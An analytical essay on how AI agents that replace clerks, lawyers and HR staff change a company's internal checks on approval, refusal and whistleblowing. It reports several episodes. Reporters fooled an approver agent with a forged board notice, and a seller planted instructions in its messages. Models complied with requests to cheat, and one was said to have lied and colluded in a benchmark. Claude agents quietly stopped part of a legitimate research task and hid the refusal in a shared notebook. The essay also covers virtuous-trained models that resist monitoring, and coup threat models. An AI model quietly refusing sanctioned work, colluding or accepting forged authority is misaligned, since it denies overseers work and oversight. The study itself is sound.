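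In the first phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, employees easily talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid and, for a time, told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. Clerks confirm bank details at vendor set-up to catch that sort of error.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for leniency toward customers but granted about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while discounts cost only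 part of it.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, since a human manager might also grant eight reasonable requests for every bad one. The stronger evidence against Seymour is Anthropic's own conclusion that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots and that the shop may have made money in spite of its manager. Anthropic considered the shared blind spots unsurprising because both agents ran on the same model.

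In one of the cases that both agents missed, an engineer asked Claudius to agree to a January onion purchase at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. An approver with the same knowledge as the requester added no protection here, and the employee who caught the problem was outside the approval process.

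The experiment illustrates correlated error but does not measure it, because Anthropic did not run the shop with an approver on a different model and changed several other things at the same time. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also kept the agents away from the payment system, so every purchase had to involve a person. The lookup procedure and the lack of payment access seem to have helped more than adding a second agent.

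Outsiders could trick the approver into giving up its authority. Anthropic lent the system to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who produced an official-looking document saying the company's board had suspended Seymour's power to approve anything. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the reporters also persuaded the system to cut all prices to zero and to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, which it gave away. The business ended more than $1,000 in the red.

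The forged document worked because the agents had no reliable way to tell who was entitled to change their authority. A human finance manager who received such a document would probably phone a board member to check. In *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) consider impersonation of an overseeing agent especially dangerous because that agent's approval is the last check before an important action.

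In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, agents acting for customers chose among agents acting for businesses. With some models, including GPT-4o, a dishonest business that planted instructions in its messages received all the payments, but Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation the researchers tried. The models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller more than making a better offer. A purchasing rule that requires three quotes would counter this tendency if the agent followed it.

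Purchasing can go wrong even when suppliers are honest. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave a Gemini-based agent named Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon's staff suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders when they no longer fit in the limited text it could consider at once. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of 120 eggs delivered to the café, which had no stove. The baristas displayed the strangest deliveries on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They handled receipt, the third step of a purchase, well, but they saw each mistake only after Mona had placed the order.

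These episodes involve old models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine, with some suppliers who overcharge or promise one thing and deliver another. GPT-6 Astra, the top-ranked model, turned $500 into an average of about $15,500. The best models tend to negotiate hard or find better suppliers. A late-2026 agent would probably be much harder to fool than Claudius was.

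However, an agent that buys profitably is not necessarily honest. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch post saying that Claude Opus 5 had "lied and colluded" its way to the top of the ranking in July 2026. The simulation scores agents only by their bank balance, so this does not show how Opus 5 would behave as a company's buyer. But separation of duties relies on the parties not colluding, and an agent's greater skill at buying does not assure that it won't collude.

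A company may also fail to notice that its agent is a poor negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees let agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that nobody approved individual deals, and that two of the experiment's four versions mixed a stronger model with a weaker one. The agents struck 186 deals worth more than $4,000, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal* (2026). People with the stronger model did better, and those with the weaker one did not seem to realise they had lost out. In procurement, a second quote would expose an inflated price only if the person or agent comparing the quotes has some idea of what the goods should cost.

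### Software that reads every transaction

Auditors usually examine a sample of payments, but software can check every payment for duplicate invoices, amounts just under an approval limit, or a supplier whose bank account matches an employee's.

There is some evidence that such tools improve results. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Anastassia Fedyk, James Hodson, Natalya Khimich and Tatiana Fedyk (2022) used the résumés of employees at the 36 largest US audit firms to estimate how much each firm had invested in AI staff. Clients of firms that invested one standard deviation more were about 5% less likely to restate, or correct, their published accounts. Firms that hire AI specialists may be better run in other ways, so the software may not explain the whole difference, but the result contradicts the idea that automation always weakens checking.

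The formula for shared mistakes also partly supports using agents. Suppose two agents on one model review every invoice and, at ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5% of the faulty ones. Together they still catch 94.5%, while a flawless human auditor who examines a random one in twenty invoices would catch about 5%. The comparison is not entirely fair to auditors, who sample to judge whether the accounts as a whole are reliable, not to find every bad invoice. But for ordinary errors, a company worried about correlation would do worse by relying on a small human sample *instead of* full automated review.

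The audit results may not carry over to agents that approve purchases. The study covers a period before companies used language-model agents, when audit firms' AI was mostly statistical software for finding patterns and anomalies in data. A supplier can try to persuade an agent that reads invoices and email, which it cannot do with a program that only compares account numbers. The audit firms were also separate from the companies they audited, and their human partners still signed the opinions, so the AI added to an existing separation of duties rather than replacing one of the parties.

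An agent could run the same statistical tests, so the gains in coverage should largely carry over. The gains against deliberate fraud may not, because the 10% miss rate is an average over faults that nobody designed to get past the reviewer. A fraudster who finds wording that gets an invoice past one copy of the model can expect it to get past the other copy too, and can reuse it next month.

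## Legal and compliance staff who can refuse

A reviewer who spots a bad request still has to turn it down, and the person asking may be senior, in a hurry and on good terms with the reviewer's boss. Refusal is an internal check when an action needs someone's cooperation and, if that person withholds it, the action stops or goes to someone entitled to decide. For example, a lawyer who declines to sign a contract has refused if the company can't send it without that signature, but one who tells a research lead "I wouldn't, but it's up to you" has only given advice.

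The refusal also has to be credible. A research lead who expects the lawyer to give in when asked again will ask again. Whether the lawyer holds out depends largely on what the lawyer would lose by agreeing and who would back a refusal.

### What backs a human refusal

Lawyers have the most formal backing. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which states adopt with changes. Under Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer represents the company itself, not the executives who give the instructions. If the lawyer learns that someone in the company is breaking the law, or is about to, in a way likely to cause the company substantial harm, the lawyer must act in the company's best interest. That normally means taking the matter to a higher authority in the company and, if necessary, to the board. If the board won't deal with a clear violation, the model rule lets the lawyer tell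 outsiders enough to prevent the harm.

The rule also requires a lawyer who reasonably believes the company fired them for reporting upward to make sure the board learns of the dismissal. An executive who fires a lawyer to suppress an objection therefore risks bringing it to the board's attention.

The duty requires knowledge, not just suspicion, and covers only violations of law or of legal duties to the company, so a plan that is merely reckless may fall outside it. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has its own version, which doesn't let lawyers disclose confidential information outside the company on these grounds. There is a narrow exception for preventing death or serious physical harm, but otherwise a lawyer whom the board ignores can do little more than resign.

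Compliance officers need no licence to practise, but regulators occasionally hold them personally liable. In 2017 Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work in that industry for three years. US authorities had accused Haider of failing to cut off sales outlets despite signs of fraud. The risk of such a penalty makes it easier for an officer to refuse a friendly colleague, because the officer can say "they'd come after me" without accusing the colleague of anything. HR officers and access administrators can rarely give that reason.

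People with this backing may still not use it. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas (2014), a lawyer the company hired to investigate, found that in-house lawyers who handled the resulting lawsuits had not raised the problem with the general counsel. They were licensed professionals and had a way to report it to their superiors.

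Researchers who are hard to replace have a kind of power that procurement staff don't. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. But the employees used their power to overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee him, so staff leverage over a company doesn't necessarily act as a check on its leaders.

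Rare skills don't make individual researchers safe from dismissal either. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI defended dismissing several safety researchers, who said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns. A contracts lawyer whom OpenAI could replace within a month has more reason to worry.

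Support staff therefore get their power to refuse mostly from their place in the process and from outside institutions such as the bar, a regulator or the next employer. An AI agent that takes over the lawyer's step has the same place in the process but little of that outside support.

Lawyers' professional duties still formally apply when their work is automated. The ABA's rules require lawyers to supervise the non-lawyers who assist them, and in 2024 the association issued guidance that applies this duty to generative AI. But the duty to go to the board under Rule 1.13 depends on what a lawyer knows. If an agent clears a request that no lawyer reads, no lawyer has the knowledge that would trigger that duty. Automating routine cases could therefore weaken the duty without anyone breaking a rule. This is an inference from the rule's wording, and no one has observed it at an AI developer.

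### The clearance that OpenAI's lawyer did not confirm

The best-known dispute over legal approval at an AI developer dates from 2023 and didn't involve AI agents. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of its leading model. New models normally went to a safety board, run jointly with Microsoft, for review before release. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need this review.

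Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported the episode in 2025. According to *OpenAI #12*, thezvi's commentary on Hagey's article, the claim was among dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, had collected before the board fired Altman. Much of the support came from screenshots of Murati's Slack messages. OpenAI's head lawyer said he had given no such advice. Windows Central, citing the Journal, also reports his denial. In a similar case, Altman told the board that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another board member, found that it had approved only one.

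Murati later gave her account under oath, in recorded testimony played in court in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth about the legal clearance, she answered "no". According to a summary by AI Directory, Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account didn't match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the safety board.

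Altman's published replies concern his honesty in general, not what he told Murati about the safety board. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, and his lawyers filed a brief objecting to the attacks, according to Tech Brew.

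Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Musk, who called on her testimony, owns another. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the board to justify removing him. A misunderstanding is also possible, because lawyers often say things like "the policy arguably doesn't cover this", which an impatient listener can hear as permission. There is good evidence that the two accounts differed, but weaker evidence about why.

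No lawyer in this story refused anything, whatever Altman intended. The legal department's approval mattered because Murati checked it, and because Kwon remembered what he had advised and was willing to contradict the chief executive. thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, considers skipping the review defensible and misreporting the legal opinion the real offence. That seems right for internal checks, because a questionable exemption does less damage to a company than a habit of inventing approvals.

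If an agent with complete logs had handled the legal department's routine questions, Murati could have looked up the answer in a minute, without relying on Kwon's memory or willingness to speak up. But an executive who wanted an exemption would no longer need to misreport the advice. After a no, the executive could describe the model as "a minor update to a reviewed system" and keep asking until the agent said yes, which would make the clearance genuine. A human general counsel would probably notice the third version of the same question, but an agent that starts each conversation afresh would miss it unless the company gave it the earlier requests. The company could also have someone read the log for repeats.

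### A workforce that needs no persuading

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most general argument for worrying about the loss of staff who can refuse. It examines how a small group, or a single person, could seize control of a country. The argument starts with the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce. This dependence spreads power, because a leader can be stopped if enough of these people refuse. If AI systems can do all of that work, and follow one leader, the leader no longer needs anyone's consent.

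They expect considerable pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms, particularly in government and the military, so they don't assume that the systems will obey every order. But they give reasons why this pressure might fail. Leaders have an interest in loyal systems even if they never plan to abuse them, and already have the authority to ask for them. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify, since laws, instructions and moral norms conflict, and an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an order is legal. In a war or another emergency, people would scrutinise the systems' design less.

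In one scenario, an AI developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for additional ethical constraints, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The finished system will carry out unethical instructions as long as they are legal, including one to give the next generation of systems a hidden loyalty.

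The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, and its conclusion is about coups, so it doesn't apply directly to a purchasing department, but a smaller version does. A chief executive who wants to release a model early needs a few dozen people to prepare the paperwork, grant the permissions and sign the forms. If AI agents do that work and accept the chief executive's instructions, the number of people who must agree could fall to two or three.

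An improper action is less likely to succeed when it needs the cooperation of more people who decide independently. Suppose it needs ten employees, each with a 20% chance of refusing regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten cooperate is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If ten copies of one model do these jobs instead and always respond alike, a 20% chance that the model refuses leaves an 80% chance that the action succeeds.

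By the same arithmetic, however, agents are the safer check when the leader needs only one willing helper. If each of ten employees has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 89%. With ten identical copies of a model that has an 80% chance of refusing, it is 20%, because every copy gives the same answer, though the leader could try another model. Both comparisons are exaggerated, since real employees influence each other and real agents vary with the wording of a request. But they suggest that automation weakens internal checks most where a wrongdoer needs everyone's cooperation, as in a chain of approvals, and may even strengthen them where one corrupt specialist would have been enough.

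### Asking people and machines to cheat

Experiments can partly answer whether agents would refuse less often than people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Participants reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the task to a machine.

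About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they delegated the reporting to a machine and could set it a general goal between accuracy and profit, only 12–16% chose full honesty. They never had to tell the machine to lie, which seems to have made them more comfortable cheating.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and both human agents and language models then acted on them. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. But when told to cheat fully, human agents usually complied in fewer than half of cases, while the models usually complied in a clear majority. A tax-evasion version of the experiment gave similar results.

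This result supports the idea that delegating to an AI agent removes a check, since the human agent who quietly reported a 2 as a 2 was doing what a good accounts clerk does. But the stakes were tiny, and the participants were online strangers who wouldn't have to work with the requester afterwards. An employee would lose more by refusing, and might also lose more by being caught cheating. The experiments therefore show that people are somewhat reluctant to cheat when someone tells them to, but they don't show that employees act on that reluctance.

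The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder to behave ethically was less effective than an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, and even the ban usually reduced the cheating without ending it. A company relying on such bans would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing in order to forbid it. Human lawyers are useful partly because they don't need a list of everything they shouldn't approve.

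The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and more recent evidence is mixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents, so the problem didn't disappear with GPT-4o. Case studies don't show how often this happens, and these come from scenarios researchers built to find failures. The same collection includes models that sabotaged code and coached whistleblowers, so not every failure was a case of excessive obedience.

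### Training agents to refuse

The obvious reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that a developer can train agents to refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the limits of the law. These agents should refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law, for anyone. They call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman".

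Older proposals of this kind required someone to translate statutes into computer code, which is hopeless for words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read a law and reason about how it applies. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies, which also aren't people. An agent could then refuse an improper request much as a lawyer can, on the grounds that it isn't allowed to comply.

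AI developers have adopted part of this approach. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, or an employee who won't break antitrust law, and applies the rule to its own requests. Forethought similarly recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups, have models follow the law, and make research agents refuse to help anyone circumvent security.

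A well-trained agent might be more willing to refuse than the employee it replaces, because it faces no personal consequences for refusing. The lawyers at General Motors had training and a duty to report problems to their superiors, but they still found it easier to settle the next lawsuit.

Many safety rules at AI developers aren't laws. In 2023 no statute required OpenAI to send GPT-4 Turbo to its safety board, so an agent that followed only the law could have helped to skip the review. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking some of a company's own promises is now illegal. But internal rules about who may approve a contractor or how long a review should take are usually more detailed than anything in a published framework. To protect those rules, an agent needs to treat company policy as binding on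 senior managers too, rather than as something any user can override with a new instruction.

Another difficulty is that an agent can apply the law only to the facts it is given, and the person who wants the approval often supplies them. Kwon could walk down the corridor and ask an engineer what had changed in the new model. An agent could message the engineer if the company allowed it to, but many review agents see only a form and its attachments.

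Staff at an AI developer may also be able to get around an agent's training to refuse. Forethought notes that employees of AI developers get access to "helpful-only" models, versions with few safety guardrails that researchers use for testing. If the company's usual agent refuses a request, someone with the right access could give the request to one of these versions instead. A bank that buys its compliance agent from a vendor has no such version. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend security strong enough to keep even senior executives from using unguarded models without authorisation. They concede that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards. But they argue that no leader can remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and that others are harder to remove if their supporters have made a convincing case for them.

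Switching from an AI model that refuses to one that complies can take a minute. An executive can also replace a stubborn general counsel with a flexible one, but that takes months, other people notice, and the departing lawyer may have to tell the board why they left.

### The refusal that took three days to find

AI agents sometimes refuse even when no one has asked them to enforce a rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes an incident in which several Claude agents were doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Their task was to find new ways to elicit a certain behaviour from a model. One agent noted in its reasoning that this amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It recognised that the work was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones.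 It recorded this decision in a shared notebook, and later agents did the same.

None of the automatic measurements revealed the change. The agents kept producing output and their scores looked normal. Someone eventually noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that a manual review caught the problem three days later.

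The case is some evidence that agents won't always do what their developer asks. The agents worked for Anthropic, on its own research, and still declined part of the job on what look like ethical grounds. But their refusal was a poor internal check. A lawyer who objects to a contract tells the person who wants it, who can then explain, change the request or appeal to someone senior. These agents told only each other, so the researchers couldn't correct a misunderstanding, and if the task had really been improper, nobody with the power to stop it would have heard.

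The agents' judgement was probably wrong as well, since the first one had recognised the work as legitimate. A human employee who makes this mistake usually delays one project until a colleague asks why it is late. Here the whole group adopted the first agent's note as policy. The incident resembles cases in which agents running on one model all miss the same fault, except that these agents spread an ethical objection.

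Human employees also sometimes refuse an order quietly, by following it slowly, losing the form or doing the minimum, and their managers may take much longer than three days to notice. Employers have ways to find out, such as asking how the project is going, but these work less well on an agent. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers had a written record of the decision and the reasons for it, which is more than most managers get from an employee who refuses quietly. That record was in the notebook from the first day, but the researchers needed a reason to open it.

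A company could reduce the problem by giving agents an accepted way to decline. If an agent must mark a task as refused, specify the part it won't do and alert a named person, the refusal reaches someone who can weigh it. This works only if agents use it, so the company would also need to check whether they are quietly underperforming instead of openly refusing, for instance by having people read a sample of the agents' notes even when the scores are fine.

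### Reviewers that resist review

An agent that refuses improper orders might also resist proper ones. Suppose an AI developer uses an agent to review contracts, then requires a lawyer to approve its conclusions. An agent with firm convictions and a good record might object that the lawyer is slower and less accurate, and look for ways around the rule. It would be defending its judgement against pressure, as the company wants it to do when a research lead pushes for an improper approval.

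Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested whether these two tendencies go together. They trained versions of several open-weight models on three sets of principles. The "Virtuous" set, based on Aristotle's ethics, emphasises honesty, justice, autonomy and self-worth. The "Subordinate" set, based on his account of the natural slave, emphasises obedience and acceptance of an assigned function. The third set contains generic principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

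In the basic training method, a model answered a question, such as how to steal from a grandfather's wallet. A second model, or the same one for the larger models, then criticised and rewrote the answer according to one of the sets of principles. The researchers trained the models on the rewritten answers, then measured how readily each one helped with ordinary misuse, such as cybercrime or harassment. They also measured attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as seeking freedom from human monitoring or acquiring wealth and power.

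The subordinate models were the least inclined to resist people, and so the easiest to misuse. The virtuous models did especially well at avoiding ordinary misuse, but the more training they received, the more often they endorsed or displayed the dangerous tendencies. The result suggests that a model reviewing contracts for a legal department may approve a bad one when someone insists if it is obedient enough to accept any oversight rule, and that a model principled enough to reject the contract may also object to the rule.

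The choice may be less stark than this. The researchers deliberately took their principles from two extremes, and a developer could train an agent both to refuse bad contracts and to accept a lawyer's approval. Most junior lawyers do both. One of the researchers' measures of danger, a willingness to stand one's ground, is a virtue in a compliance officer facing an angry vice-president, but a danger if the same officer won't hand over files to internal audit. A test that counts both as one tendency will make the trade-off look more severe than it is.

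Still, developers do aim at something like the virtuous agent. Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", and Del Pinal and colleagues quote this passage and consider their findings relevant to that approach. But Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution to accept human oversight, which their virtuous set did not emphasise, so the experiments don't show that Claude has the same problem.

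The law allows a lawyer who thinks a company is doing wrong to decline to help, take the matter to the board and resign, but not to forge the board's signature or hide documents to get a better outcome. An AI agent held to the same rules could refuse to clear a contract, provided it told a human lawyer why and left that lawyer free to overrule it. The company would then depend on the lawyer having the time to read the objection and the courage to agree with it.

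## Whistleblowing when fewer people see the work

An employee who can't stop an improper action may still be able to report it. Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Unlike refusal, it doesn't require a formal role in the process. The buyer who gave in over the purchase order can do it, and so can a colleague who overheard the phone call.

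To report misconduct, someone has to see it and understand that it is wrong, which is rarely obvious from one invoice or one access request. That person also needs a channel, such as a manager, a hotline or a regulator, and enough protection to think the risk worth taking.

Automation most directly reduces the number of employees who could witness wrongdoing. If agents process a contractor's order, contract and vetting file, no clerk sees them. Automation may also make wrongdoing harder to recognise, because an employee who reads only the cases an agent flags has less idea of what a normal one looks like. But agents keep records, so an employee who does become suspicious may find it easier to prove wrongdoing.

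### How fraud comes to light

The best evidence on reporting comes from financial fraud, which leaves losses that investigators can count. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys fraud investigators about cases they have worked on. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common route, uncovered 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of all the cases.

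Automated transaction monitoring accounted for at most 5% of detections. Fewer than half of the organisations had proactive monitoring, but even if all of them had used it and the share had doubled, tips would still have led to far more detections. Frauds caught by monitoring had typically run for seven months, compared with 12 for those found through tips.

Colleagues notice things that financial records don't show. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. An AI agent with access to the HR calendar could detect untaken holidays, but probably not a close relationship with a supplier. The survey can't include frauds that nobody discovered.

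At large companies employees expose a smaller share of frauds, but still more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. They credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. By this strict standard, employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The true figure for employees may be higher, because a journalist's story can begin with a secret tip from an employee.

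Dyck and colleagues explain the result partly by the effort it takes to uncover fraud. Some people gather evidence of it as a by-product of their normal work, whereas a securities regulator has to go looking for it. An accounts clerk, for example, learns which suppliers are real without investigating them. That knowledge is lost when an AI agent pays the invoices, unless the agent can report what it finds. The advantage of inside information was clearer in small cases than in large ones, where outsiders have more reason to investigate.

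Most people who know of wrongdoing also have good reasons to keep quiet. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of the named employees, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. In healthcare, where US law often gives whistleblowers 15–30% of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Someone who reports a breach of an AI developer's safety rules can usually expect no such reward, unless the breach also cheated the government or misled investors.

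Applying these findings to safety rules is an inference, but tips from employees are probably more important there than in fraud cases. Customers and suppliers, who gave almost a third of the tips in the ACFE survey, may notice a false invoice, but they cannot see that a developer skipped a test or let a contractor copy the weights. These violations also leave no missing money for an auditor to find.

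### Twenty witnesses or three

If each of *n* witnesses reports with probability *p*, whatever the others do, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one witness reports, is 5%. With 20 witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If agents take over most of the work and only three people still see it, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. It would return to 64% only if each of the three had a 29% chance of reporting, almost six times the original rate.

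The 5% is made up, since nobody has measured the rate at an AI developer. A more serious weakness is the assumption that witnesses act independently. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended. The share was 62% among those who believed one other person could hear it, and 31% among those who believed four others could.

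With these rates, the formula puts the chance that at least one person helps at 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners added almost nothing, because each person was less likely to act in a larger group. If employees behave the same way, cutting 20 witnesses to three would lower the chance of a report by much less than the first calculation suggests. The comparison is loose, though, because a seizure is over in minutes and calling a doctor doesn't put anyone's job at risk.

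Witnesses at the same company also share its managers, contracts and reputation for how it treats people who complain. Suppose that at half of all companies everyone is too frightened to report, while at the rest each witness has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 5%, but 20 witnesses now produce a report 44% of the time instead of 64%. Three witnesses produce one 14% of the time, as before. Automation does less damage in this example because at half the companies none of the 20 would have reported anyway.

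Colleagues can also give each other the courage to speak up. An employee who is unsure about a strange contract may ask a coworker and learn that she noticed it too. The last human lawyer in an automated contracts team would have no coworker to ask.

These corrections make the drop from 20 witnesses to three look smaller, but they don't help if the number falls to zero. If all three remaining witnesses work for the research lead, they depend on the lead for promotion, and the probability that each reports may be well below 5%. The clerks and vetting officers whom the agents replaced had less to fear from the lead.

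### What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

Support departments can also silence witnesses. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recounts that OpenAI used to make departing employees sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public facts. Legal and HR staff normally handle such exit paperwork, and they are often the ones meant to hear complaints.

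The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts. It also said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and released most former employees from the non-disparagement clauses. A group of current and former employees then published an open letter calling for a "right to warn about artificial intelligence". Their lawyers also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke securities rules.

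OpenAI's contracts changed more than the law did. LawAI points out that, by default, AI companies in most places can still deter most whistleblowing with a broad nondisclosure agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but employees have to decide whether to speak before they know how a court will rule. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a law that protected every disclosure would let a rival obtain model weights by hiring someone with access to them.

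This case weakens the assumption that human support staff protect other employees. An AI agent that sent out the same paperwork would have done no more harm than the people who sent it, and one trained to follow the law might have flagged it. The terms became public because departing employees who had received the documents were willing to talk about them, and automating HR would not have removed those employees.

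### When an agent takes the complaint

AI developers have not publicly described using an AI agent to handle complaints, so the effects of doing so can only be inferred. A company could use one to receive a report, decide how urgent it is, keep the reporter's identity secret, or pass the case to an investigator.

An agent looks most useful for receiving reports. People already prefer typing to talking. In the ACFE survey, 46% of whistleblowers who used a formal mechanism used a web form and 34% used email, compared with 23% who phoned a hotline. Unlike a form, an agent can ask follow-up questions, such as which invoice looked odd and who else was in the meeting, at any hour and in the reporter's own language. The median fraud loss was $100,000 at organisations with formal reporting mechanisms and $150,000 at those without, although the first group may also have been better run in other ways.

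Many whistleblowers don't use a formal channel. When they went to a person instead, they most often told their direct supervisor first (32% of such cases). They may want to see how someone they trust reacts before they commit themselves. An employee can tell a manager over coffee, "I might have seen something odd," but the same words feel like a formal accusation when typed into a system that keeps a record.

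Letting an agent sort complaints is riskier than letting it sort invoices. A wrongly approved invoice may turn up later in the bank reconciliation, but a complaint wrongly rated as trivial leaves no discrepancy for anyone to find. The law firm Debevoise advises companies to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless one may contain a legitimate concern. Its *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) also warns that delay can frustrate whistleblowers into going outside the company. An agent could reply within seconds, but that wouldn't make it better at judging which complaints are serious. It might also rank complaints by how specific and well documented they are, which would put a three-line complaint from a frightened junior employee at the bottom.

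A whistleblower's anonymity depends on what the system stores. A typed conversation can include their account name, the time, the device and a recognisable writing style. If the company also runs a leak-hunting system, as OpenAI reportedly does, a permission setting may be all that keeps that system out of the reporting agent's records. But an agent could also remove the whistleblower's distinctive phrasing from a complaint before any investigator sees it, and it won't tell a friend about the complaint, as an HR officer might.

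Control over the agent is the hardest problem. Suppose a complaint concerns the research lead whose team maintains the reporting agent. Someone on the team could read the complaint in the logs, or add an instruction that sends all complaints about model access to the research department "for technical context". A manager could give an HR officer the same instruction, but the officer would know about it and could refuse or report it. An agent might follow the instruction without anyone outside the research department knowing about it.

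### Agents as witnesses

An agent that reads every contract and message sees more than any clerk did. It would be an excellent witness if it reliably recognised wrongdoing and reported it to the right person.

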